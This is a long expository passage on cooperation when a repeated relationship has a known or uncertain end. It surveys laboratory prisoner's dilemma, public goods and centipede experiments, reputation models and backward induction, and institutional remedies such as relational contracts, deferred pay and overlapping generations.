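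His experiment, with 390 undergraduates in Los Angeles, separated the effect of an open future from that of sheer length. In half the sessions a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with a continuation probability of zero, one half or three quarters. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths under the die. Nobody met the same partner twice. After three games to get used to the rules, the students cooperated as follows:

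| Length of the game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds on average, by die | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Two rounds on average, by die | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | | |

In one-round games the cooperation rate was about 10 percent, so students in the last of four fixed rounds behaved much like people who would never meet again. The gap in round 1 is more telling, because both groups could expect the same number of rounds at that point and differed only in that one knew when the game would end.

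Dal Bó also tested the threshold, using two similar sets of payoffs. The first needs a weight of 0.54 to sustain mutual cooperation, and the second needs 0.45. With a continuation probability of one half, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds under the first set and 19 percent under the second.

Even 19 percent is low for a game in which steady cooperation is an equilibrium. Part of the reason is that an equilibrium is safe to play only if the other player plays it too. Suppose the workshop thinks its buyer either plays the grim strategy or always cheats. With a weight of 0.5 on the future, starting honestly is worthwhile only if the workshop is certain that the buyer plays the grim strategy. The required probability falls to 50 percent at a weight of 0.6, 20 percent at 0.75, and about 6 percent at 0.9. A rising ending risk therefore makes cooperation riskier well before it makes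 cooperation impossible. Economists call doubt about what the other player will do *strategic uncertainty*. Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, isolated it by varying group size from two to nine while holding the minimum weight constant. Cooperation fell as groups grew, which they attribute to the greater risk of relying on more people.

Experience strengthens the effect of the threshold. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had each participant play between 23 and 77 games, and cooperation decayed toward low levels where it could not be an equilibrium. Few individuals seem to calculate the threshold, however. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed all strategic uncertainty by telling people that their opponent was a computer playing the grim strategy. Only 1 to 3 percent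 behaved exactly as rational choice predicts in every game. So the threshold describes how groups respond to changes in the odds much better than it describes any one person's reasoning.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found a weaker effect. They had 80 students at Royal Holloway play a single long game under one of four rules. The first group knew that the game would last 22 rounds, while the second knew only that it would last at least 22. The third and fourth groups also played at least 22 rounds, after which the chance of another round was one sixth for the third group and five sixths for the fourth. The cooperation rates were 42, 51, 60 and 61 percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Cooperation dropped markedly only in the group that knew when the game would end, in the last three rounds.

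With their payoffs, cooperation needs a weight of at least 0.31. The third group's weight of one sixth is below that and the fourth group's five sixths is well above it, so in theory the third group should have defected from the start, but it cooperated as much as the fourth. However, each rule had only ten pairs, and in the group with the known end one pair cooperated at every opportunity while another cooperated once in 44 choices. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of 20 points. The published version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation* (2012), suggests another reason: people may need to play the whole game several times, as Dal Bó's students did, before the backward argument has much force.

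When players can respond quickly, a fixed end can even produce more cooperation than a random one. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) let 240 people in Bologna switch between cooperating and defecting up to six or seven times a second. Each played 23 games with different partners. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, and others ended at random times with the same average length. When games averaged 60 seconds, cooperation was nearly the same with a fixed end (65.5 percent) as with a random one (66.9 percent). When they averaged 20 seconds, cooperation was higher with a fixed end, at 63.3 percent compared with 52.3 percent.

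Fast responses weaken the backward argument because a player who defects gains only briefly before the partner retaliates, and because no single moment is clearly the last. Players in the fixed games defected near the end, but later and later as they gained experience. In the 60-second games, mutual cooperation broke down for the last time about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before the end in the last five.

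That explains why a fixed end did little harm. The poor results of short random games have more to do with learning. Some of these games ended almost at once, before a cheated partner had time to retaliate. Bigoni and colleagues estimate that constant defection against someone who cooperates until cheated earned 0.48 points a second in the short random games and 0.14 in the short fixed ones, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Players in the random games therefore took longer to find out that cooperation earned more. A further test used the same varied lengths as the random games but told players each length in advance. Comparing the three versions, they concluded that unpredictability slowed the spread of cooperation more than variation in length did.

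### A partner who may return like for like

Suppose again that both sides know the last order will come in December, but the buyer doesn't know whether the workshop's owner is selfish or habitually follows Tit for Tat. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt of this sort can support cooperation for most of a long game. They wrote *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) to explain why people in many experiments cooperated for at least some of the time in games of known length.

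The smallest case has two orders, in November and December. As before, the buyer will keep money back in December whatever happens, so a selfish workshop cheats in both months. That leaves the buyer with two sensible plans:

| Buyer's plan | If the workshop plays Tit for Tat | If the workshop is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in November, cheat in December | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Cheat in both months | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

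If the buyer pays in November, it gains 2 if the workshop reciprocates and loses 1 if it does not. The buyer should therefore pay if the chance of facing a reciprocator is at least one third.

If there is also an October order, a selfish workshop has a reason to use good wood at first. Suppose the buyer pays in October and will pay again in November if the wood was good. If the workshop uses green wood in October, it reveals that it is selfish and gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If it uses good wood in October, as a reciprocator would, and cheats in November, it gets 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Both kinds of workshop therefore use good wood in October, so the buyer learns nothing from it and thinks the workshop is as likely to be a reciprocator as before.

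Much less doubt is needed in longer games. This is easiest to see if the buyer pays first each month and the workshop then chooses the wood, as in the version Cox and colleagues analyse. In the last month, the buyer pays if the chance of a reciprocator is at least 1 in 3, because paying a reciprocator yields 3 and refusing to pay yields 1. With two months left, 1 in 9 is enough, and with three months left, 1 in 27. With ten orders ahead, the buyer should pay even if only 1 workshop in 59,000 is a reciprocator.

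Selfish workshops always use good wood early on, but near the end they cheat with some probability. Each further month of good wood in this last phase is therefore evidence that the workshop is a real reciprocator, and it raises the buyer's confidence just enough to justify paying the following month. Cooperation can break down at any point in this phase.

The general proof, for players who move at the same time, compares what a selfish player gains and loses by revealing that it is selfish. Once both sides know that the workshop is selfish, the ordinary backward argument applies and both cheat for the rest of the game. The workshop can therefore gain at most one successful cheat by revealing itself. If it keeps copying the buyer, the buyer can still hope that it is a reciprocator. The value of that hope grows with the number of rounds left, so copying is better when enough rounds remain.

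Kreps and colleagues derive an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either side cheats. The limit depends on the payoffs and the probability of a reciprocator, but not on the length of the game. With the workshop's payoffs and a 10 percent probability, a selfish workshop copies the buyer as long as more than 62 rounds remain, which means the first 38 rounds of a hundred or the first 938 of a thousand. The paper acknowledges that the limit is generous. For one set of payoffs, and a player certain to be a reciprocator, it allows for cheating in the last ten rounds, although cheating should occur only in the last round.

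Even doubt about what the other player knows can sustain cooperation. Suppose the buyer knows the workshop is selfish, but the workshop isn't sure the buyer knows. The workshop will still pretend to be a reciprocator, hoping to deceive the buyer, and the buyer will pretend to be deceived because doing so is profitable too. Both act this way until near the end. Further layers of uncertainty about who knows what have the same effect.

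But only some doubts support cooperation. Suspecting that the workshop's owner would use good wood whatever the buyer did gives the buyer no reason to pay. Suspecting that she enjoys mutual cooperation for its own sake does not help either if everyone knows that the buyer is purely selfish. Such tastes can support cooperation only if each side thinks the other may have them, and even then the game also has equilibria in which both cheat throughout. If a player may be playing Tit for Tat, however, every equilibrium of a long enough game has a good deal of cooperation.

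### Do people cooperate to protect a reputation?

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model by varying whether players could build a reputation. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner within each game, while another played 200 rounds with a new partner each time. The reputation model predicted behaviour in the ten-round games well. But people who changed partners every round, and so had no reputation to protect, also cooperated at a steady rate throughout. Andreoni and Miller conclude that many people really are altruistic, so the belief the model rests on is reasonable. This also means that some of the cooperation in the repeated games needed no strategic explanation.

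Other tests have given mixed results, as Cox and colleagues report in their review. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt (1988) used a similar game of trust and found that the model fitted if players assumed that about 17 percent of their selfishly motivated opponents would cooperate anyway. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1996) could match only a quarter of the individuals in their ten-round games to the model. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens (2012) let players make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Among those who returned cooperation, between a third and two thirds did so only while the game would continue, as one would expect of people protecting a reputation.

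Cox and colleagues tried to remove doubt about the other player. They had 264 students in Ohio play ten-round games in which one player moved first and the other responded. After five games with different partners, the students learned that they would play five more and that new partners would see records of their earlier play. In some sessions partners saw only the first mover's record, and in others they saw both. A responder whose record showed cheating at the end of earlier games could no longer pass for a Tit for Tat player, so under the reputation model, cooperation should have fallen when responders' records were visible.

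First movers cooperated 60.9 percent of the time when they could see the responder's record and 53.4 percent when they could not. A gap of that size could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that disclosure helps. A good record made first movers more trusting, as one would expect, but a bad record did not make them less trusting, which counts against the model.

Cox and colleagues propose that each player has a rough guess about when the other will stop cooperating and picks the best time to stop given that guess, without reasoning about the other's rationality at all. Someone who thinks the other is equally likely to begin defecting in any of the ten rounds does best to cooperate until the next-to-last one. John Kagel and Peter McGee found signs of such thinking in the messages teammates sent each other when teams of two played these games. The teams tried to guess when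 their opponents would defect and to do so one round earlier, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same. None of the messages suggested that a team was imitating an irrational player.

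## Last-round defection and its spread in laboratory games

Kagel and McGee's teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, which is only the first step of backward induction. If players keep doing this from game to game, the first defection should come earlier and earlier. Experiments with games of known length can show whether it does, and why people defect in the last round.

### Why cooperation drops at the end

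Suppose the workshop's owner deals honestly all year and then sends green wood in December. The buyer can't tell from the wood alone why she did it. She may have been honest only to keep the orders coming, or she may have been willing to deal honestly with an honest buyer to the end but expected this one to cheat.

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these motives by asking players to choose before they knew whether the round was the last. Their 180 participants at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the other responded. Each round had a 60 percent chance of being followed by another. In the main version, played by 60 people, the first mover chose one action in case the game continued and another in case it ended. The responder gave four answers, one to cooperation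 and one to defection in each case. Fear of being cheated could not explain why a responder would return cooperation only if the game continued, because that answer applied to a partner who had already cooperated.

The responders' plans divided as follows:

| Responder's plan | Share |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation, but defect in the last round | 33% |
| Return cooperation in every round, including the last | 6% |
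| Always cooperate | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Most of the responders' cooperation was strategic. Players whose behaviour Reuben and Suetens call reputation building accounted for 57 percent of the responders' cooperative choices, those who returned cooperation in every round for 14 percent, and those who always cooperated for 17 percent. When the first mover cooperated, 48 percent of responders cooperated if the game would continue, and 21 percent still did so if it would not.

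Across both roles, cooperation fell from 48 percent in continuing rounds to 15 percent in the last round. Among the pairs that actually met, Reuben and Suetens attribute somewhat more than half of the drop to first movers who expected responders to defect, and about 40 percent to responders who had been cooperating strategically. Hardly any of it came from responders retaliating against first movers. The first movers were largely right to expect defection. This breakdown assumes that first movers who stopped cooperating did so only because they expected responders to defect, on the grounds that a first mover who defects can hardly expect cooperation in return.

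These shares come from only thirty responders, each of whom played one game, and the games averaged fewer than three rounds. With the game's payoffs, steady cooperation required a continuation probability of at least 0.61, and the players had 0.60, so selfish players who were sure of each other's selfishness had no reason to cooperate even in the earlier rounds.

Cooperation drops in the last round in almost every experiment. Embrey and colleagues tabulated eleven versions of the fixed-length prisoner's dilemma from five earlier experiments. In the final round of the last game participants played, cooperation was 12 percent or less in nine versions. It was 23 and 27 percent in the other two, where players gained least by defecting against a cooperator.

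### What a surprise restart brings back

Cooperation may also drop at the end because players need several rounds to learn that defecting earns them more, and most have learned this by the last round. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, tested this idea with a *public goods game*, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In every round, each of five students divided 50 tokens between a private account and a common fund. A token in the private account paid its owner one cent. A token in the fund paid half a cent to each of the five, or 2.5 cents in all. The group earned most if everyone gave everything, but each student earned most by giving nothing and still benefiting from the others' contributions, which economists call free riding.

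In such games, contributions usually start at about half of what players have and then decline. Besides learning, one explanation, based on the reputation model, was that selfish players might give at first to keep others giving, then stop as the end approached. Andreoni told 30 students, whom he called Partners, that they would each stay in the same group for ten rounds. Another 40, the Strangers, joined a new group after every round, so they had no reputation to protect. If people gave for strategic reasons, the Partners should have given more than the Strangers.

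The Partners' average gift fell from 24 tokens in the first round to 6 in the tenth, while the Strangers' fell from 25 to 12. In the tenth round, 70 percent of Partners gave nothing, compared with 43 percent of Strangers.

In the second of his two runs, Andreoni then announced that the students had finished early and would play another ten rounds. The Partners' average gift in round 11 was within 0.2 tokens of their round 1 average, and six of the fifteen gave exactly what they had given then, though players who have learned that giving lowers their own earnings have no reason to start again. The Partners kept close to their earlier pattern for the next two rounds, and then Andreoni stopped the game because his budget had run out. The Strangers' gifts rose only briefly, from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, and were down to 5.3 by round 13.

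Many of the Partners had therefore understood the incentives well enough to give nothing, yet they gave again when they faced a new series of rounds. Andreoni concluded that neither learning nor strategy explained the decline, and suggested that people might enjoy cooperating or follow social norms. He also acknowledged that players may have learned what pays in a single round without learning to reason back from the end. The restart shows that learning what pays in a single round cannot be the whole explanation, but players may still not have learned to reason backward.

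Other researchers have not consistently reproduced the contrast between Partners and Strangers. *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), a replication, found that Partners gave more, which fits strategic play. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, counted thirteen comparisons, of which five found more cooperation among Partners, four found more among Strangers and four found no difference. In both the original experiment and the replication, however, a restart had a much larger effect on Partners than on Strangers. That result matters more for foreseen endings because it suggests that the prospect of further rounds with the same people can revive cooperation after a last-round collapse.

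Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) still defend the learning explanation in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. They point out that most experiments show players both what their groupmates did and what they earned themselves, so disappointed cooperators and confused players who are gradually learning to earn more would behave alike. They separated the two kinds of information and concluded that learning was the better explanation.

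Cooperation can also decline when no final round is in sight. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The members of a group, usually five people, were jointly liable for its loan, and all lost access to further credit if they did not repay it in full. Each member was tempted to pay a little less than their share and leave the rest to the others. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of an instalment that they paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month during a loan and rose by 4.2 points when the next loan began and the lender's staff reminded members of their duties. The decline was faster with each new loan.

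These borrowers had a reason to keep paying until the last instalment, because their next loan depended on it. Sabin and colleagues argue that motivation and effort had worn down, and members told interviewers that they became "relaxed" or "tired of paying". So a gradual decline over the rounds of a single game, like the one among Andreoni's students, is weak evidence that players are responding to a foreseen ending. A steep drop in the last round or two is better evidence. A first defection that comes earlier each time people replay the game is stronger still, and suggests that the ending's effects are spreading.

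### When the first defection comes earlier

To see whether defection spreads, researchers have to let the same people play the whole game many times. In a 1986 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker, 35 subjects played 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new partner in each game. Players typically came to cooperate until shortly before the end and then defect. As they gained experience, they intended to defect in earlier rounds, which Selten and Stoecker interpreted as learning to do backward induction. But cooperation still resumed at the start of each new game.

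Andreoni and Miller seemed to find the opposite in their ten-round games. The first defection came on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last. To explain the contradiction, Embrey and colleagues examined data on the 340 people in the five earlier experiments. Average cooperation rose with experience in every ten-round game and fell in every game of two or four rounds. In eight-round games, it rose or fell depending on the payoffs.

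Their explanation is that players learn two things at once. The first is to follow a *threshold strategy*, which means cooperating until a chosen round as long as the partner does, and then defecting. A player whose threshold is round five starts defecting in that round, or earlier if the partner defects first, and never returns to cooperation. Newcomers are rarely this consistent. They try out a defection early on, or go back to cooperating after one.

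Embrey and colleagues illustrate what happens next with a player whose threshold is five throughout the experiment, but who at first carries out this plan correctly only 60 percent of the time. Some of her early defections are mistakes. As these mistakes disappear, she first defects later on average and cooperates more often in the first round, although her plan has not changed.

The second lesson has the opposite effect. If a partner is going to defect in round five, the best reply is to defect in round four, so players who have settled on threshold strategies have a reason to move their thresholds earlier. Players who find that most partners cooperate longer than they do have a reason to move their thresholds later. An average over all players combines the effects of both lessons, so it depends on which one players learn faster.

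Players consistently learned the first lesson, to use a threshold strategy, across experiments. In the earlier studies, the share of play that exactly fitted such a strategy rose from 52 percent in the first game to 79 percent in the last. In Andreoni and Miller's data, it rose from 29 to 79 percent. Embrey and colleagues found that once players had learned to play this way, their first defection moved to earlier rounds, even in Andreoni and Miller's data.

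### What predicts cooperation in the first round

Whether players begin by cooperating depends strongly on the payoffs and the length of the game. Embrey and colleagues summarise both in a single number, the minimum probability that the buyer plays the grim strategy, rather than always cheating, for honest trade to be worth starting. They adapt this calculation about strategic uncertainty from open-ended games to games of fixed length.

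If the game has *H* rounds and the buyer plays the grim strategy, a workshop that also plays it earns 3*H*. A workshop that always cheats earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of *H* + 4, so the grim strategy earns 2*H* − 4 more. If the buyer always cheats, the grim strategy earns 1 less than always cheating, all of it in the first round, because the workshop cheats from then on. The two strategies have equal expected earnings when the probability that the buyer plays the grim strategy is 1/(2*H* − 3). That probability is 1 with two rounds, a third with three, a fifth with four, and about 6 percent with ten. It falls because extra rounds raise the gain from cooperation, while the loss from trusting a buyer who cheats stays at 1.

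(The calculation is a rough guide, because a workshop that trusts the buyer would do still better to cheat in the last round.)

In the five earlier experiments, this break-even probability explained as much of the variation in first-round choices as the payoffs and the length did together. But a longer game also requires more steps of backward reasoning, and many researchers had thought that people cooperate more in long games because they cannot reason back that far, as Nash suggested. Since most earlier experiments used similar payoffs, the two explanations led to nearly the same predictions.

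Embrey and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with undergraduates at New York University. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 points each and mutual defection 39. With the "difficult" payoffs, a player who defected against a cooperator got 87 and the cooperator got 5. With the "easy" payoffs, they got 63 and 22. Games lasted either four or eight rounds, and each student played 20 or 30 games of one kind, with a randomly chosen partner in each. Cooperation in the first and last rounds was as follows:

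| Payoffs and length | Break-even probability | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The middle two rows test whether the number of steps of backward reasoning matters. Both versions have the same break-even probability, but the eight-round version requires twice as many steps. If those steps were what kept students from reasoning their way back to defection, students should have cooperated more in the eight-round version. In the first fifteen games the cooperation rates were identical. In the later games the rate was 12 points higher in the eight-round version, but this difference was not statistically significant. With only three sessions for each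 version, the experiment cannot exclude a modest effect of the extra steps, but it does show that cooperation depended mainly on its value.

In games with a known end, experienced students cooperated in the last round only about 3 or 4 percent of the time, whatever the payoffs and the length of the game. Their first-round cooperation ranged from 20 to 88 percent, depending on what cooperation was worth.

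### How slowly the spread runs

In the easy eight-round game, the one most favourable to cooperation, last-round cooperation declined from early on as players repeated the game. Cooperation in the next-to-last round rose briefly before declining, and cooperation in the round before that rose for longer before it declined. First-round cooperation climbed to almost 90 percent and stayed there. Among pairs who got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved earlier by about one round for every ten games.

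At this pace, thirty games were too few to show whether defection would ever reach the first round. Embrey and colleagues therefore used each student's choices to estimate how the student formed beliefs about other players' strategies and how closely the student's choices followed those beliefs. They then used the estimates to simulate much longer experiments.

In the simulations of the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even after long experience. By the thousandth game, though, cooperation had fallen to 20 percent in the fourth round, 9 percent in the fifth and 1 percent in the eighth. Cooperation was still declining slowly, but Embrey and colleagues could not rule out that it would level off above zero. In the other three versions, cooperation quickly fell below 10 percent.

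The pace was slow in the easy eight-round game because students had only a weak incentive to lower their thresholds. The most profitable threshold fell from round 7 or 8 at the beginning of the experiment to round 5 or 6 by the end, but choosing a somewhat later one reduced earnings only slightly. In the difficult eight-round game, always defecting was the most profitable strategy from the first game on. When Embrey and colleagues simulated the students from the easy game playing with the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 percent within fifty games. The payoffs therefore explained most of the gap between the two groups, rather than a difference in how they learned.

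Removing the most cooperative students from the simulations sped up unraveling only slightly, which suggested that a few cooperative players could do little to prevent it. The results of a much longer experiment were more hopeful.

### Four hundred games in a month

For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. Participants logged in at the same time on twenty consecutive weekdays in August 2015 and played twenty ten-round games a day, each with a random, anonymous partner. Of the 113 who started, 94 completed the experiment, playing an average of 375 games each. Those who dropped out had not behaved noticeably differently from those who stayed.

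For the first week, the results resembled those of shorter experiments. Most players adopted threshold strategies, and their first defections came earlier as the days passed. After about the seventh day, the distribution of first defections did not change significantly from one day to the next for the remaining thirteen days. Cooperation over all rounds stayed above 84 percent throughout the month.

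Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of the 94 players, whom they call resilient cooperators. In at least 80 percent of their games after the first week, these players never defected before their partner did, even in round ten. From the second day on, they earned significantly less than the others. In a survey afterward, 38 players said they had followed such a policy despite others' selfishness, and 33 of them were resilient cooperators.

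The other 58 moved in the expected direction. One of them wrote that they started out cooperating, were cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, and then began defecting in round ten, later in round nine and eventually in round eight. Many people who looked like steady cooperators on the first day turned out not to be, so a one-day experiment would have overestimated the number of steady cooperators.

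The payoffs show how steady cooperators can halt the spread. Mutual cooperation paid 5, mutual defection 3, defecting against a cooperator 7 and being cheated 1. Consider a player who plans to defect from round nine and wonders whether to start in round eight:

- If the partner would first defect in round nine, she gains 2, because she gets 7 in round eight where she would have got 5.
- If the partner would first defect in round eight, she also gains 2, because she gets 3 in that round and avoids being cheated for 1.
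- If the partner would cooperate beyond round nine, she loses 2, because she gets 7 and then 3 where she could have had 5 and then 7.

Defecting from round eight instead of round nine raises a player's earnings only if more partners would first defect in rounds eight and nine than would cooperate through round nine. Partners who would defect before round eight do not affect the comparison. If 40 percent of partners never defect first, at least another 40 percent must first defect in those two rounds for the earlier start to be worthwhile. Without any steady cooperators, the players who cooperate longest always gain by defecting earlier, and nothing stops the process before round one.

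Mao and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a hundred players who kept updating their beliefs about one another. With no steady cooperators, defection spread to the first round within 400 games. When 40 percent of the players were steady cooperators, most of the others settled on first defecting in round eight, nine or ten, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. Cooperation unraveled completely when steady cooperators made up less than about 10 percent of the players.

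The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Mao and colleagues chose a game that was very favourable to cooperation. Its break-even probability, the measure Embrey and colleagues used, is 11 percent, compared with 19 percent in the most favourable version played in New York. Their participants also knew that the experiment would last a month and could guess that they would meet the same few dozen people repeatedly. Either fact might make people more willing to keep cooperating. With less favourable payoffs, resilient cooperators would probably be fewer and would lose more by persisting. The 40 percent is therefore not a fixed share of people in general. In Tilburg, with different payoffs and short games, only about a fifth of responders returned cooperation in the last round.

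Cooperation also rose after overnight breaks. In rounds nine and ten, it was on average 17 and 14 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before. Like the Partners in Andreoni's restart, players came back each afternoon somewhat more trusting than when they had stopped. The simulation had no overnight breaks, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not reproduce this effect.

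### Who stops first in the centipede game

In the centipede game, cooperation cannot resume once a player stops. Backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) gave players a growing pile of money, and whoever stopped the game took the larger share. According to EconPort, a teaching website, the first player stopped immediately in 7 percent of four-move games, 1 percent of six-move games, and 15 percent of games with higher stakes.

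Only one of the 138 participants took the money at every opportunity, according to an article in Caltech's magazine. Players became more likely to stop with each turn, but nine people passed even on the fourth turn. McKelvey and Palfrey explain the pattern with a version of the reputation model, in which players believe there is a small chance that the other player is an altruist. Mistakes could also explain some of the passing.

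Results from the centipede game do not carry over directly to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Because the first stop ends the game, every player must use a threshold strategy. Embrey and colleagues note that the centipede game therefore lacks the initial phase in which cooperation rises as people learn to play consistently, leaving only the tendency to stop earlier. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), which repeated the original experiment and then varied it step by step, found that play unraveled toward an immediate stop.

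Results can depend as much on who plays as on the rules. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij compared students with chess players in 2009. According to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013), 3 percent of games between students ended at the first move, compared with 69 percent of those between chess players. But people trained to think many moves ahead do not always play as backward induction predicts, and even those who follow the argument still have to judge whether the other player will act on it. When Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff had chess players play a centipede game two years later, almost none stopped at once, although many of the same players reasoned backward correctly in a game where they did not have to guess how far they could trust the other player.

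## How institutions handle people who are about to leave

Players in a centipede game can only guess how far to trust each other, but employers, business partners and voters can also change the rules. They have good reason to, because staff retire and officials reach the end of their terms on dates everyone knows in advance. Most of their methods give the person leaving something to lose on the last day.

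### A bonus that no court can enforce

Suppose the workshop's owner employs a carver. No contract can describe careful carving precisely enough for a judge to enforce it, so she promises him a bonus each December if the year's work has been good. This is a *relational contract*, an informal agreement that the parties keep only because each values the future of the relationship. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) note in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that such agreements are common within and between firms.

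Careful work brings the owner an extra 100 a year and takes effort that the carver values at 90, so together they gain 10. The carver works first, and the owner then decides whether to pay. If she pays a bonus of 90, she keeps 10 this year and can expect 10 in every later year. If she doesn't pay, she saves 90, but the carver will never take such care again. If she values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before, the later gains are worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 to her now. She will therefore pay a bonus of up to 90, and the carver has no reason to believe a larger promise.

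A promised bonus is generally credible only if it is no larger than the value of the future relationship, which is the yearly surplus times *w*/(1 − *w*) for a weight of *w*. For a perfectly patient owner, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when the ending risk rises from 10 to 20 percent a year. The limit then drops from 90 to 40, and the carver stops taking care, although careful work would still be worth more than it costs. *Incentives in Organizations* notes that changed expectations can cause large declines in output under such self-enforcing agreements, and this can happen even when the tools and the orders stay the same.

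Now suppose the owner announces that she will close the workshop in five years. In the fifth year she has no future gains to protect, so the credible bonus is zero, and by backward induction it is zero in every earlier year too. The four remaining gains of 10 don't make a bonus of about 31 credible in year one, because each gain depends on a later bonus that the carver doesn't expect to receive.

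Some cooperation survives if the relationship has value apart from the bonus. Suppose the carver's ordinary work, which a contract can cover, is worth 20 a year more to the owner than anyone else's. If he earns no more than he could elsewhere, he loses nothing by quitting, so he can credibly threaten to leave if she cheats him. She would then pay a bonus of up to 18 in year four to keep him for year five, but in year five she would still pay no bonus.

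Baker and colleagues show that bringing a relationship inside a single firm also changes each side's temptation to break its promises, because it changes who owns the work. An independent carver whose customer refuses to pay a promised bonus may be able to sell the carvings to someone else, but an employee's carvings already belong to the workshop.

### Pay held back until retirement

An employer can give workers who will soon leave a financial reason to keep behaving well. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that police officers and other enforcers of the law should post a bond on joining, draw interest on it while they served, and get it back on retirement unless they had lost their jobs for misconduct. Edward Lazear applied a similar idea to ordinary careers in 1979. In his account, a firm pays workers less than they produce when they are young and more when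 they are old, so older workers stand to lose a lot if they are caught shirking.

An employer must hold back more when it is less likely to catch a cheat. If a purchasing manager could take a bribe of 5,000 in her last week, and the firm would find out one time in four, a forfeitable pension deters her only if it is worth at least 20,000. The pension works like the refundable deposits that Salizzoni and colleagues proposed for repeated games, because she can still lose it in the final round. It must be paid some time after she leaves, or she could collect it before anyone discovered the bribe.

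Paying people early can tempt them to break the contract once they have the money. In *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) study a seller whose costs the buyer cannot see. A seller with high costs may be tempted to trade large volumes at high prices early on and then breach the contract, a strategy they call "take-the-money-and-run".

Deferred pay, however, gives the employer a reason to cheat. A firm that owes the manager 20,000 can try to avoid paying by accusing her of misconduct a month before she retires. A court may protect her if the contract defines misconduct clearly, but much of what employers want to deter is as hard to define as careful carving. Where courts cannot help, the firm's main reason to pay is that its younger workers would otherwise stop believing in their own pensions. A firm that is about to close no longer has this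 reason, so deferred pay works much better when one person leaves than when the firm closes, unless an outside trustee holds the money.

Lazear's scheme also creates foreseen endings. Older workers who earn more than they produce have a reason to stay on, and he used this to explain why firms set a compulsory retirement age.

### Partners of different ages

Cremer (1986) argued in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that people with finite careers cooperate more when they belong to an organisation that will outlast them.

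Imagine a law firm with three partners. Each stays for three years, and every January one retires and a newcomer joins. Working hard for a year lowers a partner's payoff by 4 and adds 2 to the payoff of each of the three, including her own, so nobody would do it for one year's return. But suppose the partners expect everyone to work hard in their first two years and coast in their third, and expect all hard work to stop for good if a first-year or second-year partner coasts. Each partner then gets 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 in each of the first two years and 4 in the third. A second-year partner who coasts gets 2 that year and nothing the next, less than the 4 she would have had by waiting until her third year to coast. A newcomer who coasts also ends up with only 2.

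Each of the three partners knows when their last year will come and defects in it, but the defection doesn't spread to earlier years. It does lower everyone's earnings, since each would earn 6 over three years if the oldest partner worked too. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, call such an arrangement a *seniority equilibrium*. They also describe "dependency" equilibria, in which members do little work at the start of their careers as well as at the end. Cremer's model implies that an organisation may do best to give its youngest workers the hardest tasks.

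In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved that groups whose members join and leave at different times can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if members live long enough and overlap for long enough. Unlike Benoit and Krishna's result for players who all stop at the same time, his does not require the stage game to have a second equilibrium.

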